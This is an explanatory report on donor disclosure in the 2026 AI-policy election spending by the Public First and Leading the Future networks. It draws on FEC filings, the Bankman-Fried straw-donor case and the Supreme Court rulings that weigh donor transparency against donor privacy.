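Neither law covers races for Congress, so they would not have identified the donors who funded nonprofit spending in Bores's primary or any other federal contest of 2026. State laws like these matter for AI policy because states have written most of the AI rules so far. If a group worked on both a House race and a California ballot measure, a donor could be named for funding the ballot measure work while staying anonymous for the House race.

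### Other ways a name comes out

When an organization funds a 501(c)(4), outsiders can often find the gift in the giver's own records. Private foundations must list their grants on their public tax returns, and charities and other 501(c)(4) groups generally list their larger grants to organizations. Some grantmakers, including Coefficient Giving, also publish grant databases. This method doesn't work for individuals, whose tax returns are private, or for most companies.

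The IRS is less likely to leak the names of 501(c)(4) donors than it was before 2020, because it no longer routinely receives them. The group, its accountants and its bank still have the names, and a court can order the group to hand over its records in a lawsuit.

Donors can also name themselves, as Anthropic did with its first gift to Public First Action, but they choose what else to disclose. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action mentioned that the gift could not be spent on elections, and for about two months many news outlets, including Transformer, assumed the money was paying for campaign ads. Anthropic corrected this only after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. The mistake probably helped Public First in the meantime, because it looked more evenly matched with Leading the Future than it was.

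### Ads that praise a politician without asking for a vote

In early 2026 Public First Action ran ads saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call Gottheimer, a Democrat, and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". The ads probably don't count as independent expenditures under FEC rules, even though many viewers would take them for campaign ads, because they don't expressly ask anyone to elect or defeat a candidate. If they don't count, they don't trigger the duty to name donors under the CREW ruling.

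A second FEC rule covers some of these ads. Sponsors must report broadcast, cable or satellite ads that name a federal candidate and reach that candidate's voters within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, once they have spent more than $10,000 on such ads in a year. A nonprofit has to name only donors who gave specifically to pay for such ads. The rule doesn't cover ads that run earlier or appear only online. Television stations must keep public records of who bought ads on national political issues, but these records list the sponsor and its officers, not its donors.

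The IRS applies a broader test by asking whether an ad shows a preference for or against a candidate. The preference can be subtle, as the Congressional Research Service's *Political Ads* explains. Transformer is therefore too generous when it suggests that an ad like the Gottheimer one may fall outside the agency's definition of political activity because it doesn't directly tell viewers how to vote. Factors that make an ad more likely to count include identifying a candidate and the candidate's position on the issue, running during a campaign, and targeting voters in that race. Mentioning a specific bill or an upcoming vote makes it less likely to count. The Gottheimer ad expresses a preference by calling for more leaders like him, and its general appeal to stand strong isn't tied to any bill. The IRS could reasonably count it toward the limit on campaign work.

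It is unclear whether the IRS would count the ad as election work. The factors have no set weights, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found them too vague in Freedom Path's case. If the IRS did count the ad, the group would have less room for other election work but would not have to name the donors who paid for this one.

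## What the filings of the two AI networks show and hide

Most of the money for the Public First network's election ads came through its nonprofit, so the names of the donors who gave it are private. FEC reports list almost everyone who paid for Leading the Future's election ads, because its large donors gave to a super PAC.

### Named and unnamed donors to Public First

By April 2026, only six individuals had given to Public First's three super PACs under their own names. The largest gift, $500,000, came from Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million more had come from unidentified donors. The nonprofit Public First Action had passed that amount to the super PACs. Its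 only known donor was Anthropic, which had barred the use of its money in federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors.

Public First reported to the FEC that, after Dario Amodei's $1 million gift in May, five employees of AI companies gave the Public First super PAC about $2.4 million between June 8 and June 11. Four work at Anthropic: Peter Lofgren ($999,900), Shauna Kravec ($500,000), Jan Leike ($400,000) and Nicholas Joseph ($250,000). The fifth, Kate Woolverton of Google DeepMind, gave $250,000. Counting smaller gifts, Lofgren gave the network's super PACs $1,005,000, slightly more than Amodei. Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave another $100,000 to each of the two party arms.

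Money from unnamed donors grew faster than money from named donors. The table uses donor totals through September 30, 2026, from Transformer's tracker, including its page *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Super PAC | Total raised | From the nonprofit | From the Public First super PAC | Directly from named individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy (Democratic arm) | $20.74 million | $15.40 million | $4.05 million | $0.24 million |
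| Defending Our Values (Republican arm) | $8.41 million | $7.94 million | $0.30 million | $0.16 million |
| Public First (bipartisan) | $4.91 million | $1.00 million | None | $3.91 million |

The super PACs received about $29.7 million, not counting transfers between them. The nonprofit gave $24.3 million of that (82%), and named individuals gave $4.3 million (about 14%). Another $1 million is included in Jobs and Democracy's total but isn't attributed to any listed donor. Since the list includes people who gave as little as $1,000, this money is more likely to be vendor refunds or other receipts than a few large gifts.

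The Republican arm discloses the least about its donors, because 94% of its money came directly from the nonprofit. Even the $300,000 it got from the Public First super PAC is hard to trace to specific donors, because the super PAC sent it in the first quarter, when two-thirds of its own receipts had come from the nonprofit.

These figures also show the minimum that unnamed donors contributed to spending in the cycle's most expensive AI race. Jobs and Democracy reported spending $15.03 million in support of Alex Bores. Even if it had spent all its money from other sources on Bores, about $9.7 million would still have come from the nonprofit's donors.

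Some of this money is easy to miss in the filings. Two of the super PACs list the nonprofit under two names, with and without "Inc", and counting only the larger entry in each case would miss $5.7 million of its gifts. The Public First super PAC recorded the nonprofit's $1 million as "other federal receipts", a line that also covers interest and dividends, so it doesn't appear in the PAC's contribution total.

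The nonprofit has also raised much more than it has passed on. On June 30 it announced that it had raised more than $80 million, and a person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given only its original $20 million. Other donors must have given about $60 million, or $56 million if the announcement included the named gifts to the super PACs. Brad Carson, the group's co-founder, has said employees of OpenAI, Google and X are among the donors, but no filing shows how many people gave or whether a few of them gave most of the money.

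### Tracing one quarter's money

In the second quarter of 2026, which covered the end of the Bores campaign, Jobs and Democracy received $3.3 million from the Public First super PAC and nearly $10 million from the nonprofit, according to Axios. If all of the $3.3 million counts as money from named donors, about a quarter of the total was traceable.

The true share may be a little lower, because the Public First super PAC also had nonprofit money. In the first quarter it received $1 million from the nonprofit, $500,000 from Cohen and a few hundred dollars in small gifts. It paid out about $1.05 million and began the second quarter with $446,000. The gifts had been pooled, so nobody can say whose money that was. In the worst case, all $446,000 came from the nonprofit and went to Jobs and Democracy. Named donors would then have supplied about $2.85 million of the $3.3 million, and the traceable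 share of the whole would fall from 25% to 21%.

The nonprofit's share of the money Jobs and Democracy had raised changed little in the third quarter, and was 74% at the end of September. Later donations are unlikely to change it much either, because the super PAC had already raised $20.74 million by September 30, more than the $18.49 million in election spending it had reported by December 1.

### Anthropic's $40 million

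Anthropic, the best-known donor to Public First Action, didn't pay for the super PACs' spending, at least not directly. Carson and Amodei first discussed a donation in November 2025, according to *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic's Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* (2026), a profile by Weinberg, Palazzolo and Efrati in The Information. Carson recalled proposing that the gift stay anonymous, as most gifts to such groups do, and warning that the process would be "a little messy". He said Amodei insisted on using Anthropic's name to be transparent. Carson had reason to flatter his group's largest known donor, but Anthropic did announce the gift when it could lawfully have kept quiet.

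Anthropic announced the first $20 million in February 2026, in a blog post that was vague about campaigns. FEC records did little to correct the mistaken belief that this money was paying for campaign ads. Until the first-quarter reports came out in mid-April, the records showed a single $50,000 gift from the nonprofit to one of its three super PACs, although the super PACs had already reported spending $3.48 million, according to Transformer.

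On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million gift, and this time it included the restriction in the announcement. Neither gift could be used to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office, whereas in April Anthropic had mentioned only federal elections. The statement doesn't mention ballot measures, which have no candidates.

Because of the restriction on Anthropic's $40 million, its disclosure doesn't help identify who supplied any of the $24.3 million that the nonprofit gave its super PACs. Without the restriction, Anthropic's money could have covered the whole amount. Outsiders can't check that the restriction is followed, because the nonprofit doesn't publish accounts that match gifts to spending. But Anthropic has a legal reason to enforce it, since federal contractors may not contribute to federal elections.

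Citation Needed's *Public First*, another tracker, describes the network as "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic". That is wrong for the super PACs if Anthropic's restriction has held. The description fits Anthropic's staff better, since they gave about $3.15 million of the $4.91 million that the Public First super PAC raised. Anthropic's share of the nonprofit's funding is probably a bit under 40%, based on the group's June announcement plus the second gift.

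### Leading the Future's donors

The filings of the Leading the Future network list few donors and very large sums. The main super PAC had raised $75.1 million from donors by the latest count in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Of this, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $50 million, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each, and the company Perplex AI gave the remaining $100,000. Two donors gave directly to the network's party arms. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, the Democratic arm, and a company apparently controlled by Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, gave $250,000 to American Mission, the Republican arm.

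That comes to about $75.9 million, all from named donors and 99% from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. Some small details are still missing from the record. For example, Transformer's tracker lists no employer for Anna Brockman, only a note that the committee had asked for the information under the best-efforts rule.

The often-repeated figure of $125 million from the same donors appears to include the Andreessen Horowitz money twice. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Leading the Future entered $25 million from the firm as one contribution, then listed $12.5 million each for Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as a "partnership attribution", which shows how the partners share responsibility for the firm's gift. These entries all describe the same $25 million. Campaign Legal Center (2026), in a complaint to the FEC, listed $50 million from the firm and another $25 million from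 each founder. Adding the Brockmans' $25 million gives $125 million, which is $50 million too much. Koltai named the same donors and the same total, so her figure probably contains the same error.

Counting the firm's gifts once also explains why Leading the Future appeared to be missing $50 million. It raised about $75.5 million including interest and had paid out about $52 million, leaving roughly $23 million. That is consistent with the report that it was ending the cycle with just over $20 million, so there is no need to assume that a promised gift had fallen through.

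Building the Future, a late addition to the network, was less open about its donors. The super PAC supports candidates who favor data centers and began running ads in mid-October. Transformer's tracker shows that it spent $2.51 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina, and lists no receipts for it through September 30. The super PAC's backers are probably the same as the rest of the network's, but South Carolinians had no donor list to check before they voted.

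### Perplex AI

News reports and Campaign Legal Center's complaint attribute the $100,000 from Perplex AI to Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Transformer reported that Perplexity is a government contractor and so can't legally donate to a super PAC, and that Perplex AI is technically a separate entity.

The filing leaves out facts needed to determine whether that separation satisfies the ban on contributions by contractors, such as which company holds the government contracts and whose money it was. The gift is tiny next to Andreessen Horowitz's $50 million, but it shows how a correctly named donor can still be hard to find, since someone searching the records for "Perplexity" might miss it.

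### The nonprofit on Leading the Future's side

Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4) group, launched in October 2025 with plans to run ads promoting the industry's legislative agenda in Congress and the states, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It has also funded a campaign that works with lifestyle influencers to promote the American AI industry, according to Campaign Legal Center, which cites WIRED.

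One of Build American AI's donors is known, because super PACs have to report where their money goes. The super PAC Leading the Future gave the nonprofit money in 2025, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The gift can't have been much more than $1 million, because Leading the Future paid out only about $11 million that year and sent $10 million of it to Think Big and American Mission. Transformer thinks the nonprofit almost certainly has other donors, and the network's announcements give a rough idea of how much they could have contributed. In April 2026, Leading the Future told Axios that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, but FEC reports account for only about $76 million of that. The other $64 million could include gifts to Build American AI, but also money for state committees and pledges that donors hadn't yet paid, such as the $25 million that Brockman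 later decided not to give.

Leading the Future's network might have nearly as much unnamed money as Public First Action, or very little. Public First Action is known to have sent $24.3 million to super PACs, while no report shows Build American AI sending anything to one. Leading the Future's unnamed donors have helped pay for advocacy on AI policy, but there is no evidence that they paid for its super PACs' campaign ads.

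### The complaint about hidden payees

Federal law also requires super PACs to report whom they pay. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center accused Think Big and American Mission of hiding this information by sending nearly all their money through two new Delaware companies.

Think Big had reported spending $6.7 million, 96.8% of which went to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had reported $4.4 million in spending, 94.4% of which went to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, shortly before the super PACs began buying ads, and both use mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Campaign Legal Center found no website for either company and only one other client for Summit Ridge, a Florida political committee that Leading the Future also funds.

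A committee usually has to report only the firm it pays, not that firm's subcontractors. Campaign Legal Center argues that the two companies here are extensions of the super PACs rather than independent businesses, so the super PACs have to report whoever did the work. The super PACs say they have followed the law, according to a summary of Birnbaum (2026), *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*.

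A mailbox address is weak evidence, since the Public First super PAC uses one too. So is having only one client, since a real consulting firm can start that way. The same-day registration of two supposedly independent vendors, one for each party arm, is harder to explain. American Mission also reported paying Summit Ridge for an unusually wide range of services, including television ads, text messages, website work and even banking fees. These facts give the FEC good reason to ask who did the work, but they don't prove that the companies did none of it.

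The motive is also uncertain. In *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*, Campaign Legal Center suggests that vendors may have wanted to avoid public criticism for helping opponents of AI regulation. They may also have worried about losing business, because politicians press consultants to work for only one party and Leading the Future supports both. Campaign Legal Center filed similar complaints against a super PAC active in Democratic primaries and a Republican candidate in Texas, both outside the AI networks, so the alleged practice isn't limited to AI politics.

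Hiding payees is a different problem from hiding donors. Voters can use donors' names to judge whose interests an ad serves, while outsiders can use payees' names to check whether a super PAC is overpaying its friends or using the same firm as a candidate with whom it isn't allowed to coordinate. The law also treats the two differently. Public First's donors can lawfully stay private by giving to the nonprofit, as long as they aren't using it as a straw donor, but Leading the Future's arms broke the law if Campaign Legal Center is right about the companies.

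The Public First side has been more open about its vendors, at least in some reports. In April, Jobs and Democracy PAC reported paying the consulting firm Bryson Gillette $75,720 to produce and place digital ads for Brian Poindexter, a Democratic House candidate in Ohio. Readers of that notice still could not identify most of the donors who funded the ads. For Think Big's ads against Bores, readers could learn who provided the money but, if the complaint is correct, not who made the ads.

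### Guardrails Alliance

Guardrails Alliance, which Democratic organizers founded, also pairs a super PAC with a 501(c)(4) group. It campaigns for AI safety rules and workers' rights, and against what it sees as attempts by AI billionaires to buy elections. Its super PAC had nearly $400,000 on hand at the end of June, according to Axios.

The two groups had raised $11.7 million by mid-October, but that total can't be divided into named and unnamed money because it doesn't show how much each group received. If the nonprofit spends its money only on lobbying and issue campaigns, its donors can stay anonymous without having paid for any of the super PAC's ads, much as donors to Build American AI can. If the nonprofit funds the super PAC, the arrangement is the same as Public First's.

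## The case for disclosure

The usual reasons for publishing political donors' names come from *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the disclosure rules in a new campaign finance law. The best test of those reasons in a case close to AI safety is the 2022 election, when the crypto entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried gave some money openly, some under other people's names and some through nonprofits.

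### What the Supreme Court accepted

The Court first acknowledged that forcing a group to reveal its supporters can infringe their freedom of association. The government therefore needs an important reason, and the information it demands must have a "substantial relation" to that reason. The Court accepted three reasons as important enough.

- **Informing voters.** A candidate's sources of money suggest which interests the candidate will respond to in office, often more precisely than a party label does.
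- **Deterring corruption.** People who know a politician's largest supporters can watch for favors after the election.
- **Enforcing the limits.** Officials can't tell whether someone has given too much without a record of who gave what.

The Court admitted that disclosure would deter some donors and might expose others to harassment. It left room for exemptions where donors face a real threat, but otherwise thought the public's interest in disclosure outweighed these harms.

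The U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) is best known for letting corporations spend without limit on independent election ads, but the justices also upheld disclosure by eight votes to one, as Campaign Legal Center's *The Second Part of the Citizens United Decision* points out. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, wanted to run television ads for its film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, without the required notice of who had paid or a report naming certain contributors. It argued that the ads only asked people to watch a film, so donors' names wouldn't help anyone decide how to vote. The Court answered that people have a legitimate interest in knowing who is behind an ad that discusses a candidate just before a vote, and that this interest alone justified the rules.

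In Citizens United, the justices presented disclosure as the counterpart to unlimited spending. They expected the internet to make disclosure prompt, and wrote that no earlier system had combined corporate election spending with effective disclosure. Campaign Legal Center argues that the ruling did not produce such a system, because groups then spent tens of millions of dollars on television ads without telling voters who was paying.

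### How far the three reasons apply to AI safety money

The strongest reason for naming AI safety donors is to inform voters. In *Citizens United*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited evidence that groups had run election ads "while hiding behind dubious and misleading names". The names "Jobs and Democracy" and "Defending Our Values" aren't false, but they don't suggest an interest in AI, and neither do many of the ads. A voter who traces an ad to Public First learns its cause. Donors' names would also show whether the money comes from academics, a few very rich people, or employees whose company stock could gain or lose value under the rules they are paying to promote.

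*Buckley* also contains an argument against disclosure. The U.S. Supreme Court thought voters had less need to know the names of minor parties' donors, because such parties usually have definite, well-publicized views. A defender of Public First could say the same of a group with one issue and a public website, though the argument is less convincing because the group's ads don't tell viewers what the issue is.

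Deterring corruption is a weaker legal basis for naming super PAC donors. *Citizens United* held that independent spending doesn't cause corruption, which the Court defined narrowly as trading money for official favors, excluding influence and access. By that logic, a $3,500 check to a candidate carries more risk of corruption than a $1 million gift to a super PAC that supports the same candidate. AI safety donors say they want laws, not private favors, but the details of a law can be worth a great deal to an AI company. A politician may also know who is behind a nonprofit's money when voters don't. Even full disclosure wouldn't stop the spending, so Campaign Legal Center asks for better transparency rules in its September 2026 report on the AI industry but says that only an end to unlimited spending would solve the problem.

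Disclosure helps enforcement mainly by showing whether donors followed the rules on who may give. Super PACs have no contribution limits, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not fund them, and nobody may give in another person's name. When a nonprofit supplies the money, outsiders can't check whether these rules were followed.

### Whether voters use donors' names

The informational argument depends on voters using the names. Political scientists have tested this in survey experiments. Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky showed people an attack ad from an outside group and gave some of them information about the group's donors. Those participants supported the attacked candidate more, which suggests they discounted the ad. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers presented the information. Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack ads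 from unfamiliar groups worked better than candidates' own, and that disclosing the groups' donors removed the advantage. Experiments by the law professor Abby Wood suggest that voters also judge candidates more harshly for secrecy itself.

These experiments probably overstate what FEC reports do for voters, because the researchers showed participants the information. In a real race, a journalist or an opposing campaign has to find the donor's name and publicize it in time, and in Alex Bores's primary the names of the largest donors to the Public First super PAC came out three weeks too late. The experiments therefore support naming donors in the ad itself more than quarterly reports. They also can't show that voters who change their minds are judging better, because those voters may have learned something useful from a donor's name or may just dislike tech executives.

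### What Oregon voters could see in 2022

Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had founded the trading firm Alameda Research, was the best-known donor in effective altruism. In 2022 he supplied nearly all the money for Protect Our Future, a super PAC that said it backed candidates who would help prevent the next pandemic. It spent the most on Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist running in the Democratic primary for a new House seat in Oregon.

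Because of the disclosure rules, voters could learn before they voted that Bankman-Fried was funding the super PAC supporting Flynn, which was the most important fact about the spending. In April, OPB's *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon's new congressional district* (2022) asked why his super PAC, Protect Our Future, had spent more than $7 million on Flynn, when no other congressional candidate had attracted half as much outside spending. Five days before the May 17 primary, Willamette Week's *Where Else Sam Bankman-Fried Has Scattered His Cryptocurrency Fortune* (2022) used FEC records to report that he had given the super PAC $13 million and that it had spent $10.3 million on Flynn.

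Voters didn't learn about his most recent gifts until after the primary. Bloomberg News' *Crypto's Bankman-Fried Gave $16 Million to Super PACs in April* (2022) reported the total on May 21, from new filings. Of that, $10 million went to Protect Our Future. The other $6 million matches his gift to House Majority PAC, the main super PAC for House Democrats, which had also backed Flynn. (Willamette Week later wrote that this gift became public on April 20. That is probably a slip for May 20, because the paper's own count of his super PAC gifts on May 12 has no room for another $6 million.)

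A third super PAC, Justice Unites Us, said it aimed to support Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics. Its only independent expenditure at that point was $846,000 for Flynn, who is white. Because it started spending in April, it didn't have to name its donor until May 20. Its first report listed a health care group, Protect Our Care, as the donor. When Willamette Week called, Protect Our Care said it knew nothing about the donation, and on May 24 Justice Unites Us filed a correction naming Protect Our Future. Justice Unites Us called the error a typo, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022).

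Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, despite $11.4 million in support from Protect Our Future, then a record for one PAC's spending on a candidate in a House primary. It is hard to say whether the donor's name hurt Flynn or voters tired of the ads.

### Gifts in colleagues' names

FEC records for 2021 and 2022 list $39.9 million in contributions from Bankman-Fried, at least $23.7 million from Ryan Salame, an executive at FTX's Bahamian affiliate, and $8.3 million from Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering. The three men looked like rich colleagues with different politics, since Salame gave nearly everything to support Republicans and Singh favored Democrats. According to the indictment, as reported in Roll Call's *Bankman-Fried used customer funds for campaign largesse, charges say* (2023), this split was planned because Bankman-Fried didn't want to be seen as a left-leaning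 partisan or have his name connected with Republicans. The arrangement also let him help candidates to whom he had already given the legal maximum.

Singh described in court how the donations were made. Bankman-Fried's brother Gabriel ran Guarding Against Pandemics, a political organization focused on pandemic prevention. Its staff would use a group chat to ask for donations to particular campaigns, and Salame, who had access to Singh's bank account, would wire the money. If the amount was large, the bank emailed Singh to confirm that the transfer wasn't fraud. "After some point in time, my role was to click a button," Singh testified, according to Schwartz (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried insider Nishad Singh testifies how FTX customer funds were illegally*. At one point an employee flew blank checks to the Bahamas for Singh to sign. The money came first from Singh's salary and later from Alameda,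 which was using FTX customers' deposits.

One consultant told a colleague of Bankman-Fried's that being the "center left face of our spending" would mean giving to progressive causes "for transactional purposes". FEC records list a $1.1 million gift from Singh to the LGBTQ Victory Fund's federal PAC that July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023). Anyone who looked up the gift would have found the correct recipient, date and amount, but the wrong donor.

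The group made more than 300 unlawful contributions, worth tens of millions of dollars, either under a straw donor's name or with corporate money. As a result, campaigns and PACs filed false information with the FEC, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*).

### Gifts through nonprofits

After FTX collapsed in November 2022, Bankman-Fried told the YouTuber Tiffany Fong that he had given about the same amount to both parties. "All my Republican donations were dark," he said, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried says he donated just as many millions to Republicans* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2022). He said he kept them secret because reporters are liberal and would have made a fuss, and he "didn't want to have that fight".

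The public record did not show this. CREW's *Complaint* (2022) to the FEC counted $37.8 million in disclosed gifts to the Democratic side and $320,400 to the Republican side. If he was telling the truth, about $37 million in gifts was missing from the record.

Evidence from his trial accounts for part of it. In August 2022 Bankman-Fried wired $10 million to One Nation, a nonprofit aligned with Mitch McConnell, then the Republican leader in the Senate, and Salame gave it $5.5 million. One Nation's tax return lists two contributions of those amounts, without names, according to CREW's *Mitch McConnell-tied dark money group bolstered by millions from FTX fraudsters*. Adding this $15.5 million to Salame's reported $23.7 million gives about $39 million, close to what Bankman-Fried gave Democrats under his own name. That total assumes all of Salame's gifts were really Bankman-Fried's, which may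 not be true. But if Bankman-Fried's claim was roughly true, a good part of the "dark" money was probably already in the FEC's database under Salame's name.

His explanation, that he feared liberal reporters, doesn't account for the hidden gifts to the Democratic side. According to CREW, a spreadsheet shown at the trial recorded large gifts from him and his colleagues to Majority Forward, a Democratic-aligned nonprofit.

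The One Nation gift best illustrates the corruption argument. Within weeks of the $10 million transfer, Bankman-Fried and Salame dined privately with McConnell, who was raising money for the midterms. Bankman-Fried reportedly wanted a more sympathetic hearing for his projects. One Nation gave more than $60 million that year to the Senate Leadership Fund, the super PAC that shares its office and staff. This doesn't prove that money was traded for favors, and under *Citizens United* access isn't corruption. But voters couldn't learn that the donor existed, even though he had dined with the people best placed to return a favor.

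A smaller case shows that hidden gifts are hard to judge even with internal messages. FTX staff discussed $500,000 in "dark money" support after a fundraiser for Senator Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat. Travis Ridout, a political scientist who worked on one of the voter experiments, read the messages for The Seattle Times' *FTX chatted about $500K in 'dark money' support after Sen. Murray fundraiser* and found it hard to tell what was going on.

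### The convictions and the cost to others

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023, and he is serving 25 years in prison. He lost his appeal in June 2026, the same week he applied for a presidential pardon, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). None of the counts was for campaign finance violations. Prosecutors had dropped that charge and used the donations as evidence of what he did with customers' money. But his colleague Salame pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions and defraud the FEC, and to operating an unlicensed money business, and was sentenced to seven and a half years. Singh, another colleague, pleaded guilty to six counts, including a campaign finance conspiracy, and testified against Bankman-Fried.

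Some recipients are still surrendering the money they were given. NOTUS's *Political Committees Are Still Forfeiting Crypto Kingpins' Tainted Contributions* found that House Majority PAC surrendered its $6 million in November 2024, but that the Democrats' main Senate super PAC still owed $1 million of the $3 million it had received. Women Vote, the super PAC of EMILYs List, owed $650,000 of $2.25 million from Singh. Disclosure made these debts visible, since anyone can compare what a committee received with what it has surrendered. This comparison is much harder for nonprofits. One linked to the former House speaker Kevin McCarthy told NOTUS that it had made all its payments, but did not say how much it had paid.

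Others in effective altruism also suffered. FTX's charitable fund had promised money to researchers and nonprofits, including some working on AI safety, and many never received it. Pandemic prevention became associated with fraud because staff of a group that lobbied for it had arranged some of the straw donations. Opponents of AI regulation still bring up FTX when they attack the movement's donors.

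Better disclosure rules would have prevented only some of this. With faster reporting, Oregonians would have known about the extra $16 million before they voted, and a federal version of Arizona's tracing law could have required One Nation to name Bankman-Fried if it used his money for campaign ads. But straw donations were already illegal, and the scheme worked because the donors lied. It was exposed by FTX's collapse and Singh's cooperation, not by anyone reading FEC reports. No donor list could have shown that the money was stolen, and some of the committees now repaying it had accepted it openly from Bankman-Fried.

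The precedent is therefore strongest on timing and nonprofits, two gaps in the rules that have also benefited Public First's network. There is no evidence that Public First's donors have used straw donors or other people's money.

### Should a group that demands transparency name its donors?

In April 2026, Transformer criticized Public First Action for listing "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue while using a structure that keeps the donors who fund most of its election work anonymous. This criticism doesn't depend on corruption or fraud. Transformer added that the known donors come largely from effective altruism and AI safety circles, which prize candor. It also thought the secrecy weakened one of the group's main attacks on Leading the Future, which is that its rival claims to want a national AI standard while privately fighting any regulation. Leading the Future's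 super PACs do name their donors, but names can still leave out relevant information. For example, the Brockmans give in a personal capacity, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms.

Michael Cohen, the Berkeley researcher who gave $500,000 openly, told Transformer that using a nonprofit to keep some donors private "seems pretty standard". He is right that Public First did not invent the practice, as Crossroads GPS and One Nation show. But this is a weak answer to the charge of inconsistency, because Public First asks AI companies to disclose more than has been standard in their own industry.

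A better reply is that openness about AI systems and openness about campaign money serve different purposes, as Transformer concedes. Outsiders need information about AI systems to judge whether they are dangerous, possibly to everyone. They need information about campaign money to prevent corruption and to see who is influencing elections. Public First exists to reduce the risks of AI, not to clean up politics. Transformer answers that in both cases disclosure lets the public check and criticize a powerful organization.

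The comparison also fails because AI safety laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act make companies disclose safety plans and incidents, not the names of the people who paid for the work. Someone can consistently support those laws and still think that an individual donor's name should stay private. But this argument only justifies withholding names. Public First Action could say how many people fund its election work, how much the largest of them gave, what share comes from employees of AI companies, and how it keeps Anthropic's money separate, without identifying any individual. When Transformer asked about its donors, the group declined to comment as a matter of policy.

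## The case for donor privacy

Supporters of donor privacy argue that a public list lets people punish donors for their political beliefs, and that fear of punishment stops others from giving. US courts have accepted this argument for small, persecuted groups since the 1950s. They have refused to extend it to large, well-funded campaigns, so AI safety donors would have little chance of winning an exemption in court.

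### The reprisal exemption

In the 1950s Alabama tried to drive out the NAACP, a civil rights group. A court ordered the group to hand over its records, and it produced everything except its membership list, according to *National Association for the Advancement of Colored People v. State of Alabama*, Teaching American History's annotated text of the later ruling. In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NAACP. Alabama had not disputed the group's evidence that members lost jobs and faced economic reprisals and threats of violence when their names became public. The Court reasoned that more exposure would drive members away, so a demand for names could restrict freedom of association as effectively as a direct ban. It found that Alabama had no interest strong enough to justify that restriction.

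In *Buckley v. Valeo* the Court turned this reasoning into a rule for campaign donors. It refused to give minor parties a blanket exemption from disclosure, but said a party could be exempted if it showed a "reasonable probability" that publishing donors' names would expose them to threats, harassment or reprisals from officials or private citizens. A party could offer evidence of past harassment or a pattern of threats, and a new party could point to the treatment of people with similar views. The justices were concerned about small parties because they have little money and might not survive losing a few frightened donors.

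The Socialist Workers Party met this test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Brown v. Socialist Workers '74 Campaign Committee* (1982). The party wanted to abolish capitalism, had sixty members in Ohio and raised about $15,000 a year. Someone had fired shots at one of its offices, and in the year before the trial, 22 members had lost jobs over their membership. The FBI had used about 300 informants inside the party and its youth wing, and had sent anonymous letters to members' employers and spouses.

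A party can get this exemption without suing. The Socialist Workers Party's lawyers applied for it by letter to the FEC (1990). The FEC kept renewing the exemption until 2017, when it judged the recent evidence of harassment insufficient.

### Exacting scrutiny, from petitions to charities

Courts review disclosure laws under exacting scrutiny, the test set in *Buckley*. The government must have an important interest that is substantially related to requiring donors' names, and that interest must be strong enough to justify the actual burden on freedom of association. This test is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny, which requires the government to pursue a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

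In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Supreme Court applied exacting scrutiny to the disclosure of petition signers' names. More than 137,000 people in Washington State had signed a petition to force a referendum on a law expanding the rights of domestic partners, including same-sex couples. Two groups planned to post the signers' names online in searchable form, according to a later court order published by the Washington Secretary of State. The petition's sponsors argued that releasing any referendum petition was unconstitutional, and that releasing this one was too dangerous for the signers. The Court rejected the first claim, with only Justice Clarence Thomas dissenting, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. It left the second to the trial court, which rejected it in 2011.

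The justices disagreed about how much harassment would justify an exemption. Sonia Sotomayor would have required "serious and widespread harassment" that the state can't or won't control. Antonin Scalia thought existing laws against threats were enough. *Political Participation and Civic Courage* (La Raja, 2013), a study of how disclosure affects donors, quotes his remark that "running a democracy takes a certain amount of civic courage". Samuel Alito was more sympathetic to the signers, since anyone with a computer can now find a stranger's home address or their children's school.

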